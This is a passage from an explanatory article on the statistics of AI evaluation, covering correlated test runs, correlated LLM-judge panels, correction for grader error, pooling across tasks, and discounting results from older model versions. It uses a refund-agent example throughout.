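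Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its responses are, can remove run-to-run noise, but Miller advises against it. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The test would also measure a system that behaves differently from the one customers use.

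Correlation helps when comparing two versions of a system on the same tasks, because much of the variation in difficulty between tasks cancels out. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks. Its success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 percentage points. The standard error of the improvement was only 1.2 points, but would have been about 4.5 if the two sets of results had been treated as unrelated. Similarly, the refund company could learn whether its new agent is better than the old one on these scenarios long before it knows how often either agent fails with customers.

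### When one failure makes the next more likely

The design effect treats all runs within a group alike. Failures can also come in bursts. If the refund agent's order database goes down for an hour, the agent may make bad promises in every conversation during that hour. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, represent this with two numbers. One is the overall failure rate, x. The other, λ, is the probability that a failure comes straight after another failure. To keep the overall rate at x, the probability of a failure after a success has to be

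(1 − λ)x / (1 − x).

If λ equals x, the runs are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. The chance that n runs are all clean is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 runs if the runs are independent. If half of its failures are followed by another failure (λ = 0.5), the chance rises to 22%, and at λ = 0.9 it is 73%. At λ = 1, the agent either fails every run or passes every run, so the chance of a clean record is 99% however long the test lasts.

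### Why clean tests can lower confidence

Salako and Zhao combine this model with conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the lowest confidence consistent with the few beliefs an assessor is willing to state. In the earlier example, the assessor was 75% confident that the failure rate was at most one in 100,000 and wanted to show that it was below one in 10,000. Suppose the assessor also thinks there is a 5% chance that the runs are positively correlated.

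The worst prior puts that 5% on a system whose failure rate is just above one in 10,000 and whose runs all end the same way. Such a system passes any number of tests with a probability of 99.99%. With confidence θ in the developers' goal ε, a required bound b, and doubt φ about independence, the lowest confidence after n clean runs is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)].

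| Clean runs | Lowest confidence, independence certain | Lowest confidence, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

With 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls, so no amount of clean testing brings it to 95%. With 1% doubt, it peaks at about 97.5% and eventually falls too.

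This follows from comparing the possible explanations for a clean record. A system that fails once in 100,000 runs has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent runs. If the runs were perfectly correlated, it would pass them all almost every time. The clean record is therefore evidence that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that are all too easy and checking procedures that miss failures. In tests of language models, a grader that never flags anything would have this effect.

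Confidence falls steeply because the worst prior puts the assessor's favourable belief at exactly one in 100,000. It would fall later and more slowly if the assessor could defend some confidence in much lower rates. If the assessor were 75% confident that the system never fails, confidence would keep rising, but only to about 94%. Salako and Zhao consider that belief possible for a simple reactor protection system but not for self-driving software based on machine learning, and it is just as hard to defend for a language model.

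A few failures can help, because a failure followed by a success rules out perfect correlation, so later clean runs can again raise confidence towards certainty. However, each failure greatly increases the number of clean runs needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor strongly doubted independence from the start, confidence can even stay at zero. Testers can get some of the same reassurance without waiting for a failure by giving the grader transcripts that contain known forbidden promises and checking that it flags them.

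Assuming independence does little harm when the assessor is already confident in the system and the test is short compared with the rate in question. In the table, the calculations with and without that assumption differ by only 3 percentage points after 10,000 runs. Possible negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, also matters little. It would make a long run of successes less likely, so a clean record is evidence against it.

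A small doubt about whether runs are independent changes the result only moderately if the system may be fault-free, but it can change the result greatly if the system cannot be. Salako and Zhao consider a system that has completed 100,000 runs without failure and whose developers aimed for a failure rate of one in 100,000. An assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 21,000. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the assessor can be 99% confident only that it is below one in ten.

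The best justification for treating test results as independent is the design of the test. If testers draw each conversation at random from real use, run it once and start every run afresh, most of the correlation between runs disappears, although a mistake by the grader can still affect all the results.

### Panels of graders

Language models often grade transcripts, since people cannot read thousands of them. Some evaluators use several models and take a majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem is the mathematical justification for this. If voters are right more than half the time and make mistakes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

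Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven families. In the main task, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

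The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula for the design effect applies here too, with graders in place of runs:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Nine graders were worth about two independent ones. At this correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli then simulated how the panel would have done if the nine models had made their mistakes independently. The simulation kept each model's pattern of errors and allowed for some pairs being harder than others. The simulated panel was about 94% accurate, while the real panel reached 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time.

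Better ways of combining the votes barely helped. Kohli tried estimating each model's error rates from the pattern of votes, and also tried using the correct answers to weight votes by accuracy. Across four datasets, the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, because each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

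Part of the shared error may reflect ambiguous questions. A third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most, and a panel that disagrees with the human majority on such a pair is not clearly wrong. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent ones.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a weaker correlation in a different panel. They gave five small open-weight models (models anyone can download) two prompts each, which made ten graders. Each grader chose the better of two responses from RewardBench, a dataset where the right choice is known. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent graders.

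In up to 28% of their simulated comparisons with 100 pairs of responses, counting every vote as separate evidence produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when each pair counted once.

### Whether this applies to safety grading

Judging how two sentences relate is a long way from deciding whether a response is dangerous. Hossain and colleagues come closer with PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human preferences for training safer models, where graders again choose between two responses. They compared panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, counting tied votes as wrong:

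| Panel | RewardBench: effective graders | RewardBench: majority accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF: effective graders | PKU-SafeRLHF: majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight graders | 3.75 | 60.3% | 2.95 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and five open-weight ones | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

On the safety pairs, the three leading models had an error correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%. Adding more varied models helped a little.

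The effective number of graders does not measure accuracy, as the first two rows show, and it can be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues simulated errors concentrated among graders with a shared bias, the measured correlation between votes fell and the apparent effective number of graders rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the panel's majority decisions became less reliable.

A panel with highly correlated errors can also be accurate if the task is easy enough. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions at Amazon. Their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the majority matched the final labels 95% of the time, and no single grader did better. The 95% figure is somewhat inflated, because experts decided the final label only in the 11% of cases where the majority contradicted the original label.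 The other cases kept the label on which the majority and the original agreed. An expert checked 400 of those and found that 3% were wrong.

It is therefore reasonable to expect safety graders to share errors, but not to reuse the figures of 2.2 or 3.5 for them, because choosing the safer of two responses is a different task from spotting one bad response among thousands of good ones. A written refund rule may also be easier to apply than a human preference about safety. When failures are rare, the most dangerous shared error is missing one. If every grader overlooks a promise phrased as "I'll make sure you get your money back", their unanimous approval is no stronger evidence than one grader's approval.

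### Correcting for false alarms and misses

If the grader's error rates are known, there is a standard correction. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good conversations that it leaves unflagged. With a true failure rate of p, the share of conversations it flags is

flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

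p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978), which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that act as graders.

Suppose the refund company's grader flags 1% of conversations and has a specificity of 99%. The numerator is 0.01 + 0.99 − 1, which is zero. A 1% flag rate is exactly what a grader with 1% false alarms would produce if the agent never made a forbidden promise. Other error rates give very different answers for the same flag rate:

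| False alarms among good conversations | Share of real failures caught | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 0% |
| 2% | 90% | below zero, so reported as 0% |

A grader that misses failures weakens the evidence even when it flags nothing. With 95% confidence, 300 independent runs without a flag rule out failure rates above 1% if the grader catches every failure, but only rates above 2% if it catches half.

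In the refund tests, all three flags fell in one scenario, which would happen only about once in 7,400 times if they were random false alarms. But a grader can also repeat the same false alarm across runs, for example if that scenario ends with the agent offering a voucher and the grader counts vouchers as refunds. Only three conversations were flagged, so someone can read them all to check.

### What human labels add

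Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. To get them, people have to label a sample of conversations that the grader has also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the uncertainty from this sample with the uncertainty from the test. If people label m₁ failures and m₀ good conversations, and the grader judges n others, the variance of the corrected failure rate is approximately

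When a failure rate is corrected for the grader's errors, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately [flag rate × (1 − flag rate)/n + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², where p is the corrected failure rate, n is the number of graded outputs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of known failures and known non-failures used to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The formula assumes that all these outputs are independent.

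Suppose the grader flags 2% of 100,000 conversations. In a separate sample labelled by people, it catches 45 of 50 failures and wrongly flags 5 of 500 good conversations. The corrected failure rate is 1.1%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.1% to 2.1%. About 98% of the variance comes from the sample of 500 good conversations. Grading another million conversations by machine would therefore hardly reduce the standard error, but labelling 5,000 good conversations instead of 500 would cut it to about 0.17 points.

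For this reason Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, for example ten conversations of each kind, instead of splitting all the labels evenly. They use the results to decide where further labels would narrow the interval most. When failures are rare, that is mostly among the good conversations. Finding enough real failures to label is also hard, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains only about ten if the failure rate is 1%. Testers can add failures from elsewhere, but the correction only works if the grader catches those as often as it catches natural ones.

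A weak grader makes the correction unstable because the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, gets close to zero. The correction can also fail when one system's error rates are reused for another. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these rates can differ between models. In a test on biology questions, the denominator for one grader was 0.09 when it graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's. In one such comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better model look clearly worse. The refund company therefore needs fresh labels for its new agent, even if it keeps the same grader.

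It can also use human labels more directly, by having people read some flagged and some unflagged conversations from the new agent. Suppose the grader flags 1,000 of the month's 100,000 conversations. People read 200 of these, chosen at random, and find forbidden promises in 20, so about 100 of all the flagged conversations probably contain one. They also read 1,000 random unflagged conversations and find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the other 99,000, or about 300 conversations, could still contain a forbidden promise that the grader missed. To lower that limit to 30, people would have to read about 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no forbidden promises.

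## Filling gaps with results from other tests and systems

Having people read 10,000 conversations for every kind of customer problem would be expensive, and some problems are too rare to supply that many. When there is little data on a rate, evaluators therefore estimate it partly from related rates, such as the same agent's failure rates on other tasks or other agents' scores on the same test. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely the related cases resemble the one in question, which is often hard to judge from the data.

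### Partial pooling

Suppose the refund company had written 300 separate scenarios and run each once. The agent made 2 forbidden promises in 200 scenarios about lost parcels, 5 in 90 about late returns and none in 10 about double charges. The failure rates for the separate types are 1%, 5.6% and 0%, but ten runs are too few to support the 0% estimate. Pooling the types gives 2.3% for all three, which ignores the apparent difference between parcels and returns.

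Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. For pass-or-fail tests the usual version is the beta-binomial hierarchical model, which Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, apply to tests made up of several tasks. Each type j has its own failure rate p_j, and all these rates come from one shared beta distribution:

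p_j ~ Beta(a, b)

k_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j),

where k_j is the number of failures in n_j runs. Once a and b are known, the usual beta update makes each type's estimated rate a weighted average of its own rate and the shared average a/(a + b). The type's own rate gets a weight of n_j/(n_j + a + b), so types with few runs move furthest. The sum a + b is the number of runs that the shared information is worth. With a shared average of 2.5%, the estimates are:

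| Type | Failures / runs | Own data only | Prior worth 20 runs | Prior worth 80 runs | Prior worth 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost parcel | 2 / 200 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Late return | 5 / 90 | 5.6% | 5.0% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Double charge | 0 / 10 | 0% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

The exact 95% interval for double charges is 0% to 31% when calculated from their ten clean runs alone. Adding a prior equivalent to 80 runs gives a credible interval of 0.3% to 6.1%. For a type that the company never tested, the model returns the prior, whose interval is 0.3% to 6.9%. The ten runs therefore lowered the upper limit only from 6.9% to 6.1%, and nearly all of the added precision comes from assuming that double charges resemble the other types.

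The hard part is deciding how strongly to pool. An analyst can choose the a and b that make the observed results most likely, but three types give little information about how much types vary. The company's results are less than twice as likely under the best-fitting prior in the table as under the worst. The analyst can instead give a and b prior distributions of their own and average over them by simulation. Longjohn and colleagues use exponential distributions with an average of 10,000 for each, to allow a wide range of values. On the refund results, these seemingly vague distributions would pool the three types almost completely, because they put most of their probability on priors that carry as much weight as thousands of runs.

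Pooling works better when there are many groups. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) pools results across the questions of a single test to estimate the chance that a system answers a question correctly 60 times in a row. The plain method raises each question's observed success rate to the 60th power, so a question answered correctly in all ten runs gets an estimate of 100%. Pooling lowers that estimate, since the system will eventually get some of those questions wrong. Across 104 combinations of system and test, with ten runs per question, pooling cut the average error from 12.0 to 4.9 percentage points. But on a mathematics contest with only 30 questions and five runs of each, the 95% intervals for such measures were still 25 to 30 points wide. With 60 runs per question, direct calculation was better than pooling.

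### Completing a table of scores

Estimating a system's missing test results from other systems' results starts with a table that has one row per system and one column per benchmark (a standard test with a fixed scoring method). Most cells are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23.3% of the cells. Their program, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores by assuming that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences between models.

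It first converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then models each score as

average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The offsets account for some models being stronger overall and some benchmarks being easier overall. The numbers u₁ and u₂ represent the model's particular strengths, and v₁ and v₂ represent how much the benchmark depends on each. The program chooses all these numbers to fit the known scores, with a penalty for large values, and then uses them to calculate the unknown scores.

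Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known benchmark scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. Predictions using two factors had the lowest error, and analysis of the completed table showed that the main factor tracked general capability. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation in blocks of the table with no gaps, but this is weaker evidence because the blocks were small (for example, 7 benchmarks by 11 models).

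An error of 4.6 points may be acceptable for deciding whether a coding benchmark is worth running, but it is far too large for estimating rare failures. Scores of 99% and 95% differ by less than that error, yet the second means a failure rate five times as high, 5% rather than 1%.

In a harder test, the program predicted the scores of 27 models, using only data from earlier models and a few revealed scores for the new one. The typical error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error, because the calculation counts the revealed scores as predictions with no error. Some models had little more than 20 scores available, so almost half of the scores counted as predictions for them had been given to the program.

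A few direct results on a task can predict a model's score about as well as many results from other tasks and models. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 18 tasks and 93 models. The best method for predicting a model's score on a task it had never attempted had an average error of 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the model's results on eight of the task's questions had an error of 0.092. The two set-ups differed somewhat, so the small gap means little, but running eight questions takes little effort. Combining those eight answers with other models' responses reduced the error to 0.073.

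The systems in the table also have to be connected by shared benchmarks. If two groups of systems took entirely different benchmarks, their scores cannot show whether one group is better or its benchmarks were easier. A hierarchical model will still produce an estimate, but Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, point out that its priors cannot replace the missing evidence. In a public collection that Helm and colleagues describe, 59% of pairs of models shared no benchmark.

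Agents present another obstacle because each combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Hardy and colleagues measured how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank what they test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models scored only 0.15 to 0.84, since a model that does well in one scaffold may do worse in another. The refund company should therefore be wary of borrowing test results from another company's agent just because both agents use the same model.

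### The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition

A contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, measured how well programs can make such predictions. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, by the Stanford research group AIMS, sets out the rules. A program receives descriptions of an AI system and a test question, and states the probability that the system will answer correctly. The questions come from benchmarks that the organisers kept private, so a program cannot have learned how hard they are.

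For each pair of system and benchmark, the program makes predictions after receiving 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's results on other questions from that benchmark. The final score is a weighted average of the six Brier scores, in which the first and last count half as much as the others. A program that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. Entries closed on 20 November 2026, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*.

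One entry is simple enough to show where its accuracy comes from. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predict

(2m + s) / (2 + n),

where s is the number of successes among the n revealed results and m is a prior average. The prior counts as two observations. If m is 50% and the system got 6 of 7 questions right, the prediction is (1 + 6)/9, or 78%. To set m, they used 17.7 million public results. Where possible, m is the system's own average on other benchmarks, and otherwise it is the average over all systems.

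On 79 public pairs of system and benchmark, the results were:

| Revealed results | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.253 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.187 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.178 | 0.08 |
| 31 | 0.174 | 0.06 |

The program gives every question in a benchmark the same probability, so its calibration error is the gap between the predicted and actual success rates. This gap averaged 24 percentage points with no results from the benchmark and 6 points with 31 results. Using the success rate on 31 random questions as the prediction would give about the same 6-point gap. Most of the remaining Brier score comes from not distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

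With no revealed results, the prior built from millions of results scored slightly worse than always answering 50%. Over all six stages, its average score was 0.2003 (lower is better), compared with 0.1996 when every prior mean was replaced with 50%. Giving the borrowed information the weight of 32 observations instead of two worsened the average to 0.229.

These figures come from data that Ergun and colleagues used repeatedly while developing the program. The program scored 0.188 in its one run on the contest's hidden data.

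The comparison suggests that a system's average over assorted benchmarks predicts its score on an unfamiliar one poorly, and that a few direct results soon outweigh it. It does not show that borrowing never helps, because in 46 of the 79 pairs the program had too little information about the system and used the overall average instead. That average was close to 50%, so the two priors were nearly the same for those pairs.

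That lesson does not apply to rare failures. The prior quickly stops mattering when success rates are spread between 0 and 100%, as they are across benchmarks, but it still matters a great deal when failures are too rare to appear in the sample, as in the earlier example of 300 clean runs.

### When the new system is stronger than the old ones

Much of the research on borrowing results aims to reduce the computation that benchmarks require. The evaluator runs a new model on a small subset of questions and uses older models' full results to predict its score on the rest. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. Each benchmark had results for at least 84 models, and the methods used 50 questions per new model.

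When the "new" models were chosen at random, using results from older models made the estimates more accurate. A regression trained on the older models to predict the full score from results on 50 random questions had an average error 37% lower than averaging the 50 results. Choosing the questions cleverly instead of at random improved accuracy only slightly more.

They then used the weaker models as the old ones and the strongest as the new ones, which is closer to a developer releasing a better model. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average. The regression had learned a pattern among weak models, such as which questions they get wrong together, and that pattern need not hold for a model that gets most of them right. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, improved on several of the older methods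 when the old and new models were similar, but found much the same limit when the new models were the strongest 30%.

The exception in both studies was a method that Zhang and colleagues adapted from statistics, augmented inverse propensity weighting. It uses older models' results to predict the new model's result on every question, then corrects those predictions with the real results. With n of N questions tested, the estimate is

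average of real results + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for untested questions − average prediction for tested questions).

Suppose a model is tested on 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and gets 80% right. Predictions based on older models' results average 70% for those 50 questions and 65% for the other 950, which suggests that the untested questions are harder. The estimate for the whole benchmark is 80% + 0.95 × (65% − 70%), or about 75%. The predictions were 10 points too low on the tested questions, but an error that affects all questions equally cancels out. Poor predictions mostly remove the method's advantage over the plain average, rather than pulling the estimate towards the older models' scores.

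The gains were modest, and shrank as the new models became less like the old ones. Newer methods may do better. Tironi and colleagues cite BayesAME, a 2026 method that chooses questions as the test proceeds and beat a random-sample average with stronger models. Still, an evaluator testing a new and unusually capable system should use the random-sample average as the baseline, because its error does not depend on how similar earlier systems were.

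### Results missing for a reason

Pooling and score completion both treat whether a score is missing as unrelated to its value. That is reasonable if a laboratory ran out of money halfway through an alphabetical list of benchmarks, but not if a developer left out unfavourable results.

Suppose six companies each test a similar refund agent on 1,000 independent conversations. Three find 4, 6 and 8 failures and publish their results. The other three find 20, 30 and 40 failures and do not publish. The pooled failure rate is 0.6% in the published results but 1.8% across all six.

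The selection also makes the estimate look too precise. The three published rates differ no more than they would by chance, so a hierarchical model estimates that refund agents vary little. It then pools the results strongly and gives a new agent a narrow interval around 0.6%. More published results selected in this way would narrow the interval further without moving it towards the true rate.

Public tables of scores have at least some of this problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' own scores may be more favourable than independent ones, and that well-known models and benchmarks are overrepresented. These warnings do not show how many bad results developers withhold, and neither does the usual accuracy check. That check hides some published scores and predicts them from others, so a method can pass it easily and still be far off on unpublished results.

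The remedy has to come from outside the table. A buyer can ask a developer for a list of every test it ran, including those without published results, or can pick some of the empty cells at random and run those tests. If neither is possible, the analyst can at least calculate how much the answer depends on the gaps. If a fraction f of results is missing and the missing systems fail d times as often as the published ones, then

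overall rate = published rate × (1 − f + f × d).

When half the results are missing and the published failure rate is 0.6%, the overall rate is 0.9% if the missing systems fail twice as often (d = 2) and 1.8% if they fail five times as often (d = 5). The analyst cannot estimate d from the data and so has to justify a range for it.

### Testing the borrowing itself

The most useful check is to hide all the results for a system or a benchmark, predict them from everything else, and compare the predictions with the actual results. Hiding scattered cells makes the test too easy, particularly if the table contains near-copies of the same model or test, because a hidden score can be predicted from the near-copy's score.

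In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) held out models and tasks at the same time. They had results from 65 models on 163 tasks. In each of 20 rounds, they set aside ten models, showed their program a few of those models' answers on some tasks, and had it predict their scores on 112 other tasks. The average error was just under 7 percentage points after 16 answers and still above 5 after 128, so eight times as much evidence about the models' general abilities reduced the error by less than 2 points. However, they chose the ten models at random, and their main analysis left out models that reason at length before answering. An evaluator assessing a system stronger than its predecessors should hold out the newest or strongest systems instead.

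The refund company can run a small version of this check by leaving out the late returns. Its agent failed in 2 of the other 210 runs, or about 1%. If late returns had the same failure rate, 5 or more failures in 90 runs would happen only about 0.2% of the time. Strong pooling would therefore have badly underestimated the failure rate for late returns, so the company has little reason to trust strong pooling for double charges.

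Evaluators should also compare the accuracy of each held-out prediction with that of the plain average of a few direct results, which borrowing is meant to improve on. If the method also gives intervals, checking their calibration takes many held-out cases. With only ten, intervals that contain the true rate 80% of the time still have about an 11% chance of containing it in every case. Ergun and colleagues did not check their intervals in this way, so their falling calibration error supports the program's average predictions but not the ranges around them.

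Choosing the related cases by their results also helps. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every benchmark in the same subject category as the one they were predicting, the error did not clearly change. The error rose when they removed the benchmarks whose scores had correlated most closely with those of the predicted benchmark. A test labelled "customer service" may therefore be a worse source of evidence about the refund agent than a test of rule-following on which similar agents have failed at similar rates.

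## Using results from an older version or an earlier time

A new system is usually most similar to its previous version. The refund company's evidence, equivalent to about 1 failure in 100 independent runs, comes from the version it has just replaced, so the company has to decide how much weight to give those results for the new version.

### How results go out of date

A result can go out of date because the system changed. The refund company knows that it updated its agent, but suppliers of hosted models also make changes without announcing them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for over four months, looking for shifts in the probabilities the models gave to a single next word or word fragment. It found pervasive undisclosed changes. These shifts may not alter the failure rate, but sometimes behaviour changes a great deal.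 *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that a published evaluation may therefore describe a different system from the one people are using.

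Users can change while the system stays the same. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Between March and May 2026, software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of its interviews. The right answers can also change, which *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes from a change in the inputs. If the refund company shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, some promises that were correct before the change become forbidden.

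A test can also become less informative over time. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics textbook, includes an exercise on how repeated public use makes a benchmark stale. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, so that the model memorizes the answers, or a test can become so easy that every system passes. Private tests have a similar problem. If the refund company's developers rewrote the agent's instructions until it passed the one scenario it had failed, passing that scenario again is weak evidence of how it will handle other customers.

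Before attributing a change in scores to any other cause, evaluators should check that the grader hasn't changed. Zhang and Esposito found that two reviewers scoring the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The average score stayed flat after the stricter reviewer joined, although the agent had improved by about half a standard deviation over the whole study.

### Why the date is a poor guide

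*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* audits 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model tested in each study was typically 281 days old when the study appeared, with a range of 11 to 939 days. Even a newly published study could therefore rely on old evidence. In three studies published on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested had been released 455 to 722 days earlier. The author declined to estimate a fixed monthly rate at which evidence loses its value.

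A model's age is also a poor guide to whether old results still apply. Two models released 200 days ago may have been followed by very different numbers of newer versions. A company can also keep the same model but give it new tools, a new search system or new instructions, which can matter as much as replacing the model. Some conclusions also last longer than others. A ranking of models may be wrong after one release, while a finding about how customers respond to an apology may hold for years.

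Often nobody can tell how much a tested system differs from the current one. Only 7 of the 40 studies identified the exact version they had tested, and only 3 clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. The author chose the studies for variety, so these counts don't show how common the problem is across the field.

### Giving old results less weight

A power prior keeps the old results but counts each one as less than a full observation. It raises the probability of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1:

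prior for the new rate ∝ initial prior × (probability of the old data at that rate)^w.

For tests that pass or fail, this means multiplying the old counts by w. If the old version failed k times in n runs and the initial prior was Beta(a, b), the prior for the new version is

Beta(a + wk, b + w(n − k)).

With a Beta(½, ½) initial prior, the refund company's 1 failure in 100 gives:

| Weight w | Prior for the new version | Average failure rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
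|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.5, 99.5) | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | Beta(1, 50) | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.25 | Beta(0.75, 25.25) | 2.9% | 9.4% |
| 0.1 | Beta(0.6, 10.4) | 5.5% | 19% |

At half weight, the company should expect about 2,000 forbidden promises a month and can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5.8%. Reducing the weight raises the average because it moves the estimate towards the initial prior, which here has an average of 50%. The rise is therefore not evidence that the new version is worse. If the initial prior were concentrated near zero, reducing the weight would lower the estimate.

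The method assumes that the old results are still informative about the new rate, only less so, and the analyst has to choose w. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the weight that gives the best predictions on average. For a single failure rate it is

w = 1 / (2nD + 1),

where D measures how far apart the old and new rates are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For an old rate p₀ and a new rate p,

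D = p₀ ln(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)).

If the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, D is about 0.0031 and the best weight for 100 old runs is 0.62. A weight of 0.5 is about right if the rate rose to 2.3% or fell to 0.3%. The derivation assumes large samples, so these figures are only rough guides when the data contain a single failure.

Under the formula, the weighted old runs should also count for no more than 1/(2D) runs, however large n is. This limit is 160 runs if the rate went from 1% to 2%, but only 20 if it went from 1% to 5%. A million old runs at full weight could therefore be much worse than none, because they would outweigh the new results.

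The company can't calculate D exactly, because D depends on the new rate, which it is trying to estimate. Reznik notes that a rough guess is good enough, since doubling the best weight makes the predictions only slightly worse. An analyst can also estimate the weight from how well the old and new results agree. But *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that this method never gives the old results full weight. As the samples grow, the estimated weight goes to 0 if the results conflict, but it doesn't converge to 1 if they agree. If the company has results from several older versions, it can give each its own weight, as *From priors to performance* (2026) describes for historical data sets in general.

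### Letting the rate drift

A power prior has no clock in it. A drift model does, because it assumes that the failure rate takes a small random step in each period. Analysts usually apply the steps to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps the rate between 0 and 100%. If the log-odds have variance P just after the test and each month's step has variance q, then after s months the variance is

P + qs.

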